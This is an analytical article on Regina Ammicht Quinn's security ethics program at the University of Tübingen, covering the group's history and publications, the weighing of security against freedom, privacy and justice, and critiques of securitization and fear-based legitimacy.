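# Regina Ammicht Quinn's Program of Security Ethics at Tübingen

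## What is security ethics, and how did it begin in Tübingen?

Security ethics (in German, *Sicherheitsethik*) is the study of whether, how and for whom a society should produce security, and what moral harm this might do. Its practitioners study airport scanners, surveillance cameras, police work and disaster relief, as well as the idea of security itself, which people now apply to pensions, drinking water and personal data as readily as to terrorism. In the 2000s, Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen in southern Germany, and a group of colleagues set out to make it a field of its own, alongside medical and environmental ethics.

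Ammicht Quinn came to security ethics from German studies and theology. IxTheo's *Ammicht Quinn, Regina 1957-*, an entry in a theological bibliography, lists her birthplace as Stuttgart and her occupations as Germanist, theologian and ethicist. Her writing on security draws on both fields, discussing Homer's Circe and Leibniz's defence of God's goodness alongside plane hijackings and pension funds. At Tübingen she is a professor of ethics at the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW). She was the center's speaker, the board member who represents it, when she led the 2016 expert opinion described below. In 2019 she shared the post with Thomas Potthast, according to IZEW's *Jahresrueckblick 2019*.

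All seven faculties of the university send delegates to the IZEW's council. The center's annual review, *Jahresrückblick 2025*, lists six research groups on subjects from education to robotics, including one on security ethics.

### Ethics inside the research

"Ethics in the sciences" is the center's program as well as part of its name, and it means that ethicists should join research while it is still open. In *Sicherheitsethik*, the volume she edited in 2014, Ammicht Quinn describes their work as asking what an action presupposes, what may follow from it and what people could do instead. She rejects the familiar roles of approving scientific findings, technologies and political decisions after they have been made, and of supplying a finished set of rules that would make the world good if everyone obeyed them.

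Ammicht Quinn uses "ethics" to mean critical reflection on the morality that people actually live by. She thinks people need it because neither habit nor law can completely guide a person's life. Ethics can be purely descriptive, but prescriptive ethics has to answer what it is right to do in a conflict and what a good life is. For her, the second question repeatedly becomes the question of what kind of society we want to live in.

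The pairing matters for security because someone who asks only about right action can examine whether a particular search or camera is permissible without ever considering whether a town full of permissible cameras is a good place to live. It also explains her impatience with lists of values. "Values", she writes, has become a loose term for anything vaguely moral and vaguely good. In her view, a value becomes definite only when it conflicts with another, and ethicists should analyse that conflict.

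The second question also leads her to place security ethics within the ethics of culture, which studies the meanings and practices that a society shares. In her view, security has a material side (locks, scanners, patrols) and a symbolic one, and nobody can judge a security measure without looking at both. An ethicist therefore has to make explicit the assumptions behind people's choice of one way of producing security over another.

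Ammicht Quinn traces how the meaning of security has changed. Cicero, whom scholars credit with coining *securitas*, used it as a philosophical term for freedom from sorrow, the condition of a happy life. Within about a century it appeared on the back of a coin of the emperor Caligula, personified by his sister Agrippina, to advertise the public order that Romans supposedly owed to him. Well into the modern period, Europeans also regarded security as a gift from God, nature or fate. Later they treated it as something a person could earn by deeds or by faith, and later still as a product that somebody has to make. Ammicht Quinn insists that the older meanings never quite disappeared. The tabloid *Bild*, for example, ran the headline "Where was God?" after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004.

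Ammicht Quinn compares the demand for security with the demand for hygiene. Plastic gloves at the butcher's counter reassure customers, although staff tend to wear one disposable pair for many tasks and the food ends up no cleaner. Purity was once a matter of the soul and its redemption, and in her view something of that urgency has shifted to the cleanliness of bodies and food. She believes that the demand for security has inherited a similar urgency from the hope of salvation. The idea is suggestive but hard to test. It would explain why security debates are so heated, but so might steady news coverage of attacks and disasters, and philosophical texts and a headline are not enough evidence to choose between the two explanations. The more modest claim, that people mean more by "security" than a low rate of harm, does not depend on this history.

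### Safety and security

The subject is harder to delimit in German because *Sicherheit* means both safety, which is protection from accidents, and security, which is protection from deliberate harm. Ammicht Quinn also cites another distinction from Tzschoppe and Canpolat, in which safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment. A nuclear plant, for example, needs safety measures to avoid poisoning its neighbours and security measures to protect it from attack.

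Security measures against attackers tend to restrict basic rights, while safety from accidents usually raises questions about who is liable, who is responsible, and whether poorer or less powerful people live with more of the risk. Ammicht Quinn soon qualifies this division, though. Security also raises questions of justice when guards treat people of a certain appearance, origin or religion as suspicious, and safety raises questions of privacy when an emergency service monitors its own first responders.

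Ammicht Quinn finds that accidents and attacks raise some of the same questions: who defined the problem and in whose vocabulary, who answers for an action whose effects appear far away or much later, and how well people judge the risk. Following the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, she notes that people overrate new risks and underrate established ones, so they fear hijackings too much and road traffic too little. These misjudgments affect what voters ask for and what governments fund, which is one good reason to study accidents and attacks in the same field.

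The ambiguity carries over into the group's English. One of its web pages is titled IZEW's *Department of Safety ethics*, but the text below the title uses "security ethics" throughout.

### From an aviation project to a research group

The IZEW's *Research Focus Security Ethics* dates the group's start to 2006 and traces its origin to a growing interest in the future of aviation security. Michael Nagenborg, Tobias Matzner and Heiner Koch, who all worked in the group, give 2008 in their chapter in Maring (2014), *Bereichsethiken im interdisziplinären Dialog*, a collection on how the specialised branches of applied ethics relate to one another. The two dates are compatible because researchers at the center were studying the ethics of security technologies in 2006, in a European project called TeraSec, but the center only brought its projects under a common structure in 2008, after more externally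 funded ones had followed. According to Nagenborg, Matzner and Koch, it did so because the projects needed a place to exchange results and the work needed more visibility, which would also help to win the next grants.

The Federal Ministry of Education and Research provided much of the money through its civil security program, which funded non-military research on protecting people and infrastructure from crime, terrorism and disaster. One of these projects, THEBEN, provided ethical guidance on terahertz detection systems, which are used in body scanners. In 2009 Ammicht Quinn and her colleague Benjamin Rampp published an article that described the ethical problem more generally.

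*Sicherheitsethik* followed in 2014 as number 16 in a series on internal security. The series editor, Hans-Jürgen Lange, draws mainly on political scientists, sociologists, criminologists and lawyers. The book has 19 chapters, including the introduction, by nine authors. The first of its four parts relates ethics to fear, power, globalization, democracy and the concept of security. In the second, Koch discusses privacy, freedom, justice, responsibility and the problems of "normalization", the pressure towards a norm. The third part covers arguments and cases, including poverty and crime, the difference between accepting a measure and its being acceptable, and the unclear boundary between civil and military technology. The last part deals with policy advice and ends with a practical guide for developers that THEBEN produced.

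The book is a collective work. Ammicht Quinn wrote the introduction alone and three other chapters with co-authors, while Koch wrote six. All the texts came out of discussions within the Tübingen group, which Ammicht Quinn praises in the preface as a way of doing critical scholarship beyond formal peer review. These discussions gave the book a shared vocabulary, but they also meant that the first book-length statement of the field had no chapter by an outside sceptic.

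A three-day conference, "The Value of [In-]Security", brought outsiders to Tübingen in July 2015. The keynote speakers included the philosopher Onora O'Neill, from Cambridge and the House of Lords, and Charles Raab from Edinburgh. In the announcement, Karbe (2015) promised an ethical analysis of the values in insecurity as well as security. The theme covered smoking, diet and self-tracking alongside surveillance technology, so the organisers were already applying the word "security" very widely.

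Practitioners then asked for an expert opinion. Deutscher Präventionstag, the organisation that runs the German Prevention Congress, a large annual meeting on crime prevention, had begun to worry that prevention can itself threaten people's freedom of action. It called a discussion of the ethics of prevention urgently necessary and made it the congress's main theme for 2016. Ammicht Quinn and seven colleagues wrote the opinion. "Prävention und Freiheit" (Prevention and Freedom) takes up 128 pages of the proceedings and is printed as Ammicht Quinn, Baur-Ahrens and colleagues (2017), *Gutachten für den 21. Deutschen Präventionstag*. Only four of the eight had written for the 2014 volume. The program was by then continuing beyond the contracts of the people who started it, an achievement for a group that depends on project funding.

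One of the newcomers, Marco Krüger, leads the group in 2026, according to IZEW's *Dr Marco Krüger*. He studies resilience, the capacity of people and institutions to cope with crises, and the group's agenda has shifted toward it. IZEW lists four projects for 2025. One concerned the control of water supply networks, another disaster management that includes people with disabilities, and a third care during the pandemic. The fourth, led jointly by Krüger and Ammicht Quinn, concerned how perspective creates security or insecurity. The water project has since ended, and the pandemic project was due to finish in January 2026.

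Most of this is safety in the English sense. Body scanners and video tracking, the topics that made the group's name, are now less prominent. The basic idea has lasted better. In *The Shroud of Security* (2024), a notice of a blog article by Krüger, IZEW credits Ammicht Quinn with the point that security is one value among many and therefore must have limits.

### Does it need to be a separate field?

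Ammicht Quinn argues for the new field by analogy. Medical ethics, bioethics and environmental ethics arose from advances in medicine and the natural sciences, which people sometimes also experienced as threats. She concludes that a security ethics is needed because security has now become a guiding theme in nearly every area of life and has taken on the form of a basic value.

The analogy holds only in part. Medical ethicists have a profession to talk to, a science to learn from and hospitals to visit. Ammicht Quinn's examples of security range from investments to safer sex, and no single profession covers them all. She describes the spread mainly of a word and a way of seeing things, and it is not obvious that one discipline should study everything to which the word is applied. Her best reply is that the spread is itself a cultural development to be explained, and that a specialist in medical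 or business ethics will see only a small part of it.

Nagenborg, Matzner and Koch think a new branch of ethics needs no strong justification, because naming one is a proposal that other researchers will take up or ignore. They concede that most questions of security ethics could be studied in other fields. The journal *Bioethics* devoted an issue to security in 2008, and computer ethicists had already written about face recognition. But these questions are marginal in each of those fields, and nobody there is responsible for connecting them. In a separate field, researchers can build up technical knowledge together, and outsiders know where to look. Researchers can also consider the details of a particular device together with the question of what happens to a society that sees its troubles as security problems, two subjects that tend to become separated.

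This is the better argument, I think most readers would agree, since one can check whether the promised connections appear.

 It also leaves room for the answer to be no.

In the same collection, Günter Ropohl calls the specialised branches of ethics a wrong turn, because technology, business and society are too entangled for specialists in any one branch to understand their own subject. Armin Grunwald argues against an "inflation" of such branches, with nanoethics as his example. Nagenborg, Matzner and Koch share some of this concern. They worry that ethicists with their own conferences and journals can easily lose contact with the rest of philosophy, and that when a security project pays ethicists, their presence can suggest they approve of it even where they objected.

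The group also disagreed about the name. Some feared that English speakers would take "security ethics" to mean military ethics. Others considered "ethics of security technologies", which would have left out the social questions. In 2010 an author named Merz had also used the German word, *Sicherheitsethik*, for a new civic duty to help maintain public order. The Tübingen group wanted nearly the opposite, a discipline for questioning whether security deserves its central place.

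Whether a field exists depends partly on whether it has handbooks, chairs and journals. Maring tabulated the branches of ethics covered in eight German-language books published between 1998 and 2012. Technology ethics and business ethics appear in all eight, the ethics of culture in two, and security ethics in none. He mentions security ethics only in a list of further branches, along with climate ethics and hacker ethics. All eight books came out before the 2014 volume, so the table shows only the program's starting point and not its later progress.

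The evidence from Tübingen is more recent. IZEW names three professorships whose holders automatically belong to its council: ethics of the biosciences, medical ethics, and the ethics of globalization and business. None is for security ethics, and Krüger holds a senior research post. His articles have appeared in security studies and disaster research journals, such as *Security Dialogue*. They reach security specialists there but do little to define security ethics as a separate branch of ethics. Even within the center, the boundary is loose. For example, a project on trustworthy AI for the police belongs to the robotics and AI group.

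IZEW has described the research focus as "unique in Germany", which sets the group apart but may also mean that security ethics is not yet an established field there. Demand from outside academic ethics is easier to find. The Prevention Congress wanted the 2016 opinion, and since 2022 Krüger has sat on the Baden-Württemberg state parliament's commission of inquiry on a "crisis-proof society".

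## How should security be weighed against freedom, privacy, justice and trust?

Ammicht Quinn begins by distinguishing two ways of understanding security. People can treat it as one value among others, which competes with freedom, privacy and justice and sometimes loses, or as the precondition for realising any value. She warns that the precondition view tends to make security absolute and so removes it from ethical discussion. Two people can debate whether a search is worth the loss of privacy, but if one of them believes that nobody can have privacy without security, every reason the other gives for valuing privacy becomes a reason for more searches.

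### The case for putting security first

In the 2016 opinion, Ammicht Quinn and colleagues trace the precondition view to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who argued that people without a common ruler live in a war of all against all. They have good reason to leave the use of force to a state, because nobody can plan a life in constant fear of death.

The American philosopher Henry Shue stated the idea more carefully in *Basic Rights* (1980). For Shue, a right is basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. Physical security passes this test, since people do not really have freedom of assembly if others can beat them up for attending a meeting. In 1983 the German constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee argued for a fundamental right to security, on the grounds that a state has a duty to protect its citizens from each other as well as to restrain its own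 conduct. In July 2013 Germany's interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, under pressure over American mass surveillance, called security a *Supergrundrecht*, a "super fundamental right". Matthias Leese, who wrote the second chapter of the 2016 opinion, takes this to mean a right that overrides the others.

Friedrich's position is further from Shue's than it looks. Shue also counts subsistence and some liberties, such as political participation, as basic, and he asks for protection against standard threats, not every conceivable one. Ammicht Quinn grants that without a basic measure of security people could not plan their actions or achieve justice, but she also calls privacy a precondition for personal and cultural development. Jessica Heesen, who wrote the third chapter, makes a similar claim about individual freedom, because people cannot freely weigh anything unless others recognise their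 capacity to decide. If there are several preconditions, the fact that security is one of them does not settle which should give way.

Ammicht Quinn's main reply is that survival is necessary for a good life but not sufficient. She calls the opposing attitude "everything beats being dead" and points out that it is hard to defend even in medicine, where the question may concern a single patient. She illustrates the point with Circe, the sorceress in the *Odyssey* who turns Odysseus's men into pigs. In a retelling by the novelist Lion Feuchtwanger, the men refuse to become human again because the sty is safer than the sea. For Ammicht Quinn, the sty stands for a warm, safe society that has stopped thinking. But we can't tell from the story how much danger a person should accept for a fuller life, and Feuchtwanger's sailors at least chose for themselves.

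Heesen quotes Hobbes's remark in *Leviathan* that by safety he meant the other comforts of life as well as bare preservation. She accepts "security first" where people fear for their lives, but thinks that in an established democracy security means above all the security of democratic rights. She concludes that security is always a means to a free society and never a value in itself. Leese, one chapter earlier, calls security valuable in itself. On his view, if a measure makes people safer but leaves them less free overall, the added safety still counts for something, while on Heesen's view the measure has nothing in its favour.

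Some critics think this discussion is a luxury. They say nobody will care about data protection once terrorists have blown up Cologne Cathedral or a football stadium, and they like to quote Bertolt Brecht's line that food comes first and morality after. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues answer that Brecht's line itself makes a moral claim, namely that the duty to give people what they need to live outranks duties based on convention or property. Those who put security above everything else also make a moral claim, so they must give reasons for it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to skip ethics altogether, but it does not show that putting security first is wrong. For that, Ammicht Quinn needs her argument about survival. The critics may be right about how people will feel after an attack, but that seems a reason to think about the limits on security beforehand.

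### What goes wrong in the weighing

If security is one value among others, people have to compare what they gain and lose when it conflicts with the rest. Germans call this a *Güterabwägung*, a weighing of goods. Ammicht Quinn describes it as asking how much money, freedom, justice or privacy we are willing to give up for security. We may give up too much, or we may not get the security we expected in return.

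In 2014 she listed three problems with such weighing:

- People disagree about what freedom or privacy is, and so about what they are putting on the scales.
- The usual classification covers basic goods such as life and health, needs such as food and housing, and the moral qualities of people and institutions. People also have to consider relationships, skills and chances to participate.
- The choice is often between two evils, so that somebody suffers serious harm whatever the decision.

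In 2016 she applied the choice between evils to counterterrorism. The worse the greater evil appears, the worse the "lesser" evil people will permit, so a sufficiently terrible scenario can justify almost anything.

She also pointed out that security concerns an uncertain future, while the loss of freedom or the discrimination that comes with producing security often happens now. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp (2009), in *It'll turn your heart black you can trust*, had already observed that proactive security measures draw their legitimacy from events that may never happen, which gives their advocates a motive to exaggerate. Uncertainty alone is not a decisive objection, since people also insure against fires that may never happen. But insurers have good statistics on fires, and attacks are rare. As long as no attack happens, it is hard to tell whether a measure is working or useless.

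Ammicht Quinn then names three points at which weighing security against freedom fails. A security measure may reduce the risk for some people but burden others. The freedoms the danger threatens often differ from those the measure restricts. And people differ in how much risk they are willing to accept.

An invented case shows how these points work. Suppose a football club with 30,000 spectators at each match decides to search 3,000 of them, and its stewards mostly pick young men. The size of the danger can come from real figures. Marco Krüger's chapter on football in the 2016 opinion reports about 21 million spectators in Germany's top three men's divisions in 2014/15, of whom 982 were injured, or 0.0047 percent. At that rate the club should expect one or two injured spectators per match. If the searches prevented half of these injuries, which is a generous assumption, the stewards would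 make more than 4,000 searches for every injury they prevented. (The average hides the difference between a quiet match and a derby, critics have found fault with the police's methods of counting, and the figure already includes the effect of existing checks.)

Whether preventing one injury justifies 4,000 searches depends on who is searched. A family in the main stand walks straight in and benefits from whatever safety the searches provide, while the same young men queue to be searched every fortnight. A brawl threatens the family's freedom to watch a match unharmed, whereas the search restricts the young men's freedom to move and assemble without a stranger going through their pockets. People also differ in how much risk they accept, and an average would describe neither a father with a small child who wants no risk at all nor a nineteen-year-old who thinks a rough atmosphere is part of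 the afternoon.

These problems arise outside security too. Taxes and speed limits also burden some people more than others, and governments still have to set them. So the three points don't rule out weighing, but they do show that a single sum for "society" leaves out most of what people would want to know before deciding.

### Can security and freedom be balanced at all?

Leese raises a more radical doubt in the 2016 opinion. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, he questions whether an optimal balance exists. He adds that people who talk of balance tend to overlook how the burdens are distributed, what side effects follow, and whether an act might be wrong whatever its results. He also takes up Ben Hayes's argument that anyone who treats human rights as ethical concerns to weigh against security has already conceded that a state may legitimately reduce them. Ammicht Quinn, following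 the political theorist Mark Neocleous, asks whether the balance is a "myth" whose only purpose is more security. She doesn't answer the question, and she accepts that weighing can make sense in particular cases.

Her caution is justified, because the radical versions claim too much. Constitutions allow legislators to limit most rights, so weighing rights against security does not betray them. Nor does weighing always favour security. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law on storing telephone and internet records because it was disproportionate. Neocleous's suspicion is still a useful warning about debates in which security is always favoured.

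Sometimes there is little to balance. Heesen notes that hardly anyone regards compulsory car inspections as an attack on civil rights. Even with measures against violence, people may assume a trade-off that doesn't exist. Krüger describes a trial in North Rhine-Westphalia in which the police spent 13,000 fewer hours on football than in the previous season, although there were ten percent more league matches. The number of injured people fell by 21 percent, compared with 24 percent nationwide. There is no sign that the reduction in policing made matches much less safe, though this doesn't prove that fewer officers make a stadium safer.

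Ammicht Quinn proposes thinking on two levels instead of weighing all values together. On the first level, some acts are forbidden whatever they might achieve. Her examples are torture to save lives, collecting and linking data from many areas of people's lives without cause or suspicion, and exposing some people's most intimate sphere for the sake of security. Following Kant, she argues that each involves using human beings as a means to an end. On this view, people cannot rank dignity against other values. On the second level, where no such prohibition applies, people have to rely on judgments of prudence, which are provisional recommendations for a particular situation.

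The division is sensible, but the list of prohibitions needs more argument than she gives it. Kant forbids treating people *merely* as a means, and collecting people's data might not do that if it also protects them. The court that struck down the storage law in 2010 did not consider all such storage impermissible. Torture is a much clearer case. By listing mass data collection alongside it, Ammicht Quinn makes the ban on such collection look more settled than it is. This matters because whatever counts as a prohibition is never weighed.

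Her account of privacy gives the ban some support. She understands privacy as the respect a society owes to each individual's vulnerability, including a right not to be known against one's will. People who had to consider how every remark might look in public would hardly speak or assemble freely. A community that protects privacy is to that extent more secure, so it is misleading to set privacy against security. But she does not make privacy absolute. The safety of vulnerable people at home, for example, must not be treated as a private matter.

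### Justice and trust

Ammicht Quinn thinks justice often gets too little attention beside freedom and security. Security is limited because nobody can produce or pay for complete security for everyone, so people have to distribute it fairly. They should also limit it themselves, because a free community that pursued ever more security would eventually stop being the community it set out to protect. People need to distribute the side effects of security fairly too. A measure can work and still be unjust if some people can buy protection and others cannot, or if guards suspect members of one group more than other people.

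According to the closing chapter of the 2016 opinion, prevention is fair when the people it restricts also benefit from it, and unfair when it restricts some people so that others benefit. By this test, the stadium searches are easier to defend if most fights break out among the young men, since the searches then protect them too, than if they mainly reassure spectators in the main stand. As a general rule, though, the test is too strict. A court that orders a violent husband to stay away from his wife restricts him for her benefit, and few people would call that unfair. The test fits people who have given no cause for suspicion, which is why it is so important that, as the chapter also demands, nobody should come under suspicion for belonging to a group, a demand the club's stewards would not meet.

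Many people hope that trust will resolve such conflicts, and Ammicht Quinn's favourite story of successful security depends on it. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He needs information about the danger, a rope that holds, and companions who can tie a good knot and will untie it afterwards. Ammicht Quinn later reverses the story, so that the Sirens' song is the promise of absolute security and people need protection from it.

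Odysseus himself ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, and he knew when the danger would be over. People who live under a new security law often have neither advantage, so Ammicht Quinn refuses to treat trust as a virtue that ethicists should promote. She accepts that the police work better where people trust them. But people who are trusted no longer need to justify themselves, so an authority can demand trust in order to avoid questions. Trust within a group can also go along with hostility to outsiders. She cites the literary scholar Jan Philipp Reemtsma, who describes families and gangs as the basic settings in which trust forms, since both can resolve a crisis of trust by throwing somebody out.

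Democracies therefore need institutionalized distrust. Regular elections are the standard example, because voters can remove a government without first proving that it has done wrong. For digital surveillance, Ammicht Quinn wants criteria for this kind of distrust more than she wants trusting customers. She admits that distrust cannot replace trust entirely, because people will only demand controls if they believe the demand can have some effect. Leese's comparison of the police with private security firms supports her. The police have to answer publicly when they abuse their powers, and companies are harder to hold to account in this way.

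A trial in Hanover suggests how police might come to deserve trust, by giving reasons for what they do instead of asking people to trust them without any. Krüger reports that in the 2007/08 season the police sent conflict managers to meet visiting fans, give them practical information and explain any intervention. In a survey, 70 percent of the participating fans thought this improved relations with the police, though we can't tell from their answers whether violence fell.

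### Does the general rule decide anything?

Ammicht Quinn's most general rule is that no basic value may disappear completely for the sake of others, and that people should act according to a "logic of appropriateness". She calls this approach promising but very basic, and the stadium case shows how basic it is. The rule permits the club to search everyone, a random tenth of the crowd or nobody at all, because some privacy and some security would remain in each case.

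It is also unclear whether "completely" applies to each person or to society as a whole. If the rule protects the total amount of freedom in a society, a government could lock up a small group of innocent people and still comply. To be of much use, the rule has to protect each person, but then much of that protection comes from the absolute prohibitions. German constitutional law is similar. No statute may affect the essence of a basic right, but most cases depend on whether a measure is suitable, necessary and appropriate.

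Ammicht Quinn goes further with a rule of thumb that the solution to a problem should not cause greater problems than there were before. Under this rule, the club would at least have to compare thousands of searches with the injuries they might prevent. But that comparison requires weighing goods, with all the difficulties she has described. Her rules limit the options, and people still need judgment to choose among those that remain.

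It therefore matters who chooses. Heesen's ideal is that people who are subject to security rules should be able to see themselves as having written them, and in his chapters in the 2014 volume, Heiner Koch also aims to make security decisions more democratic. In the stadium, however, the 30,000 spectators could easily vote for searches that only 3,000 of them would undergo. Ammicht Quinn lists rights to object alongside transparency and participation, and a right to object would probably be more useful to the young men at the gate than a vote.

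## What is wrong with turning social problems into security problems?

Spectators who vote on whether a club should search people at the gate have already accepted that a football match is a security matter. If they had seen the fighting as a problem of alcohol or too little youth work, searches might never have come up. Much of the Tübingen group's criticism concerns this earlier step of treating a problem as a security matter. In Ammicht Quinn's 2014 volume, for example, Heiner Koch asks whether poverty leads to crime, but also how other people come to regard the poor as a security risk.

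Scholars of international relations call this step securitization (*Versicherheitlichung*): people come to treat an issue as a security threat, so that unusual measures seem justified. The fullest account of it in the group's main texts is Matthias Leese's chapter in the 2016 opinion by Ammicht Quinn and colleagues. Ammicht Quinn herself more often warns against a different problem, making security absolute. A government can treat floods as a security threat and still weigh protection against other concerns, and someone who puts security above everything may see few things as threats. The trouble is greatest when both problems occur together, because every issue newly treated as a threat then outranks all other concerns.

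### Who decides what counts as a threat?

Leese begins by noting that the list of security problems keeps changing. Governments that once worried about enemy armies and nuclear missiles now also worry about terrorism, climate change and migration, and they want to protect power grids as well as borders. People moved between countries long before anyone called migration a security problem, so the movement alone can't explain the new label. Leese concludes that security is a social construction. The dangers can still be real, but somebody has to persuade others to treat them as security problems.

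According to Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, who developed the theory in the 1990s, the process begins when someone declares that a threat endangers the existence of something people value, such as their state or their way of life. If a broad public accepts the claim, the matter seems urgent, and the government can take exceptional measures that people would hardly have tolerated in normal times. If the public does not believe the claim, the issue has not been securitized. Leese's example of the process is the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

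Didier Bigo, a French political scientist, thinks routine matters more than spectacular emergencies. Security agencies cooperate, officials follow procedures and technicians build databases, and as they work, their professional knowledge determines what counts as a threat. Nobody has to declare an emergency, and the public may barely notice.

Leese opens his chapter with a case that fits Bigo's account well, though he doesn't use it to illustrate that account. In 2013 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that police had visited a 22-year-old with no criminal record to tell him they were watching him. Analysts had used data on people's social ties to calculate who was most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The police warned those at the top of the list, offered them help with finding a job or claiming benefits, and threatened to punish any future offence with full severity. The offer of help shows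 that the police knew they were also dealing with a social problem, but it came from the police, together with a threat, to someone who had done nothing.

The two accounts suggest different defences against securitization. If Wæver and Buzan are right, journalists and opposition parties can stop it by convincing the public that the threat is exaggerated. If Bigo is right, public scepticism is of limited use because nobody asks for the public's agreement, and people need control over agencies and their databases. Leese doesn't choose between them, but he points out that both describe a struggle over who may define danger, in which people appeal to statistics, long experience or secret information. In November 2015 the German interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, invoked secret information that would only have alarmed the public, so citizens had to accept or reject a threat without knowing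 what it was.

None of this shows that securitization is wrong. Leese himself says that security measures may harm a society but need not. Police in many countries long treated domestic violence as a family matter, and it was an improvement when they began to treat it as a danger they had to prevent. So a critic has to say what goes wrong in a particular case. With poverty, I think the answer is fairly clear. When a council sees poverty as a source of crime rather than as hardship, it asks how to protect everyone else from poor people instead of asking what poor people need.

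### Fear as a source of legitimacy

In their 2009 article, Ammicht Quinn and Rampp try to explain why people accept such claims. They begin with the political scientist Christopher Daase's distinction between threats and risks. For Daase, a threat requires an actor who intends harm and has the means to cause it. Terrorism often doesn't fit this definition, because the authorities may not know who the actor is. "Risk" is then the better term, which Daase defines as the probability of a future harm that people can influence by acting now. With terrorism, the harm could occur anywhere and at any time, and politicians infer from this that they must act before anything has happened.

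Ammicht Quinn and Rampp, again following Daase and his co-authors, write that politicians can justify such proactive security measures when nothing has happened by constructing threats, exaggerating risks, blaming particular people for diffuse problems, or lumping separate dangers together so that they look more dramatic. One of their examples is a 2007 headline according to which Wolfgang Schäuble, then interior minister, considered a nuclear attack a matter of time.

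Ammicht Quinn and Rampp use the case of "Little Albert" to explain why vague warnings work. Albert was an infant on whom the American psychologists John B. Watson and Rosalie Rayner experimented in 1920. For some weeks he played happily with a white rat. When he was eleven months old, Watson struck a steel plate with a hammer just behind the boy's head as he reached for the rat. After a few repetitions Albert was afraid of the rat, and also of rabbits and fur coats. His mother took him away from the hospital before Watson could undo the effect.

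Ammicht Quinn and Rampp compare a warning of deadly attacks that gives no details to a hammer blow, and public fear to the molten metal from which the next hammer is made. Frightened people demand more protection, and the authorities respond with measures that remind everyone of the danger.

The comparison works best for the way fear spreads. Albert became afraid of things that resembled the rat, and someone who hears constant warnings about terrorism may become wary of any stranger with a rucksack. The comparison is weak in other respects. Watson and Rayner frightened one baby with a harmless animal and a noise they made themselves, while terrorists had killed people in New York, Madrid and London. Adults can also dispute a warning, and after enough false alarms they may stop listening.

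Ammicht Quinn and Rampp cite Wæver and Bigo only in passing, side by side, but their own mechanism matches neither. In Wæver's account the public accepts a claim, and so could also reject it, whereas Albert only reacted. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp write that those who swing the hammer hardly need to ask for trust, because they can count on a conditioned response. Yet the article ends with a call for an enlightened, unexcited and open public discussion of fear, and people who can hold such a discussion are not much like Albert. The argument makes most sense if conditioning is a tendency that people can resist once someone has pointed it out. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp make pointing it out one of the jobs of ethics.

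### What the polls and newspapers show

They cite two sets of figures as evidence that fear has its own history. In a Gallup poll of August 2008, 44 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat afraid that they or their families would become victims of terrorism, up from 35 percent in 2002, although the second major attack that people feared in 2002 had not come. The sociologist Frank Furedi counted 2,037 uses of the phrase "at risk" in British newspapers in 1994 and 18,003 in 2000. Lars Svendsen reported similar results for Norway.

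The poll figures, which Ammicht Quinn and Rampp took from Daniel Gardner's book *The Science of Fear*, show that fear can be higher after several years without a major attack at home, but they don't show why. Two polls six years apart can't show whether the fear rose steadily or jumped after an event such as the bombings in Madrid or London, which Americans saw on the news between the polls. The percentages also don't show whether the fear was excessive, since a person who is "somewhat" afraid may have quite a realistic idea of the danger.

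Furedi's count ends in 2000, so the attacks of 2001 can't explain it. This supports the article's claim that attitudes to fear had begun to change earlier. But the count also depends on how many newspapers and pages the search covers each year, and the phrase appears in stories about threatened jobs and rare birds as well as crime. The count also measures what journalists wrote, which may differ from what their readers felt.

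Ammicht Quinn and Rampp write that from the later nineteenth century, many educators attacked the habit of frightening children into obedience, and parents came to feel ashamed of fearful sons. Today, parents teach boys and girls to fear traffic, strangers and food additives. This is a real change of attitude, but Ammicht Quinn and Rampp group together very different cases, since a small child has good reason to be afraid of cars.

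None of this evidence tests whether official warnings frighten people into wanting more security measures. A researcher would have to measure people's fear before and after such warnings, then see whether the frightened ones wanted more measures. The article supports a weaker claim, that fear doesn't simply follow the facts and can influence what people regard as a security problem without anyone discussing it. That is enough to justify asking about fear in security debates, but not to accuse a particular government of producing it.

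### The security paradox

Ammicht Quinn also thinks that as a society becomes safer, it can tolerate less insecurity and demands more security. She calls this longer-term development the security paradox and refers to a 1987 book by Adalbert Evers and Helga Nowotny for the idea. In the 2014 volume, she writes that people in the global North live in the safest societies that have ever existed, yet security has become their guiding concern. If she is right, a government can't end the demand for security by providing more of it.

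Ammicht Quinn finds it too simple to say that people demand security because they are used to it. She goes back to Leibniz, who distinguished three kinds of evil: the metaphysical evil of being mortal and vulnerable, the physical evil of pain, and the moral evil of other people's malice. As long as people believed in a history of salvation, they could understand their mortality as part of it. Without that belief, she argues, they redouble their efforts against pain and malice, and the demand for security has taken on the urgency that religious salvation once had.

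She combines this with the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's argument that people who are free to shape their own lives lose some of the security of belonging somewhere. The resulting unease has no obvious culprit, so they blame strangers. This is the closest Ammicht Quinn comes to explaining how a social problem becomes a security problem. Worries about work, family or one's place in the world turn into suspicion of the people at the station. She says the relief doesn't last, because security of this kind keeps producing new insecurity.

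Leese mentions a more mundane cause when he discusses the growth of private security firms. People have become richer and own more, so they want more protection. If so, the paradox is small, because the safest societies also tend to be the richest. Wealth explains burglar alarms and guards in shopping malls rather well, but Bauman's argument seems to explain better why people fix on strangers. Comparing equally rich countries that differ in how religious they are would help show how much the loss of religious belief adds.

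### Baldwin's questions

Ammicht Quinn and Rampp recommend countering inflated talk of security with questions that the American political scientist David Baldwin proposed in 1997: security for whom, for which values, how much, from what dangers, by what means, at what cost and over what period?

Suppose a town council wants "more security" on a station square where homeless people gather to drink. If it asks for whom, it may find that the homeless are robbed there most often. If it asks for which values, it has to say whether it wants to protect commuters from injury or from an unpleasant walk to the train. If it asks how much, it has to decide how few assaults would make the square count as safe. Patrols may be cheap this year, but the town will have to pay for them every year, and the drinkers may just move two streets away. A hostel may cost more at first but last longer.

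Baldwin's questions keep the council from hiding a housing problem behind the word "security", though they don't show that it should build the hostel. They are especially useful when a warning names no attacker, target or date. Ammicht Quinn and Rampp add that political scientists, sociologists and economists should ask them too. Ethicists contribute in particular by bringing out the value judgments in the answers, including their own.

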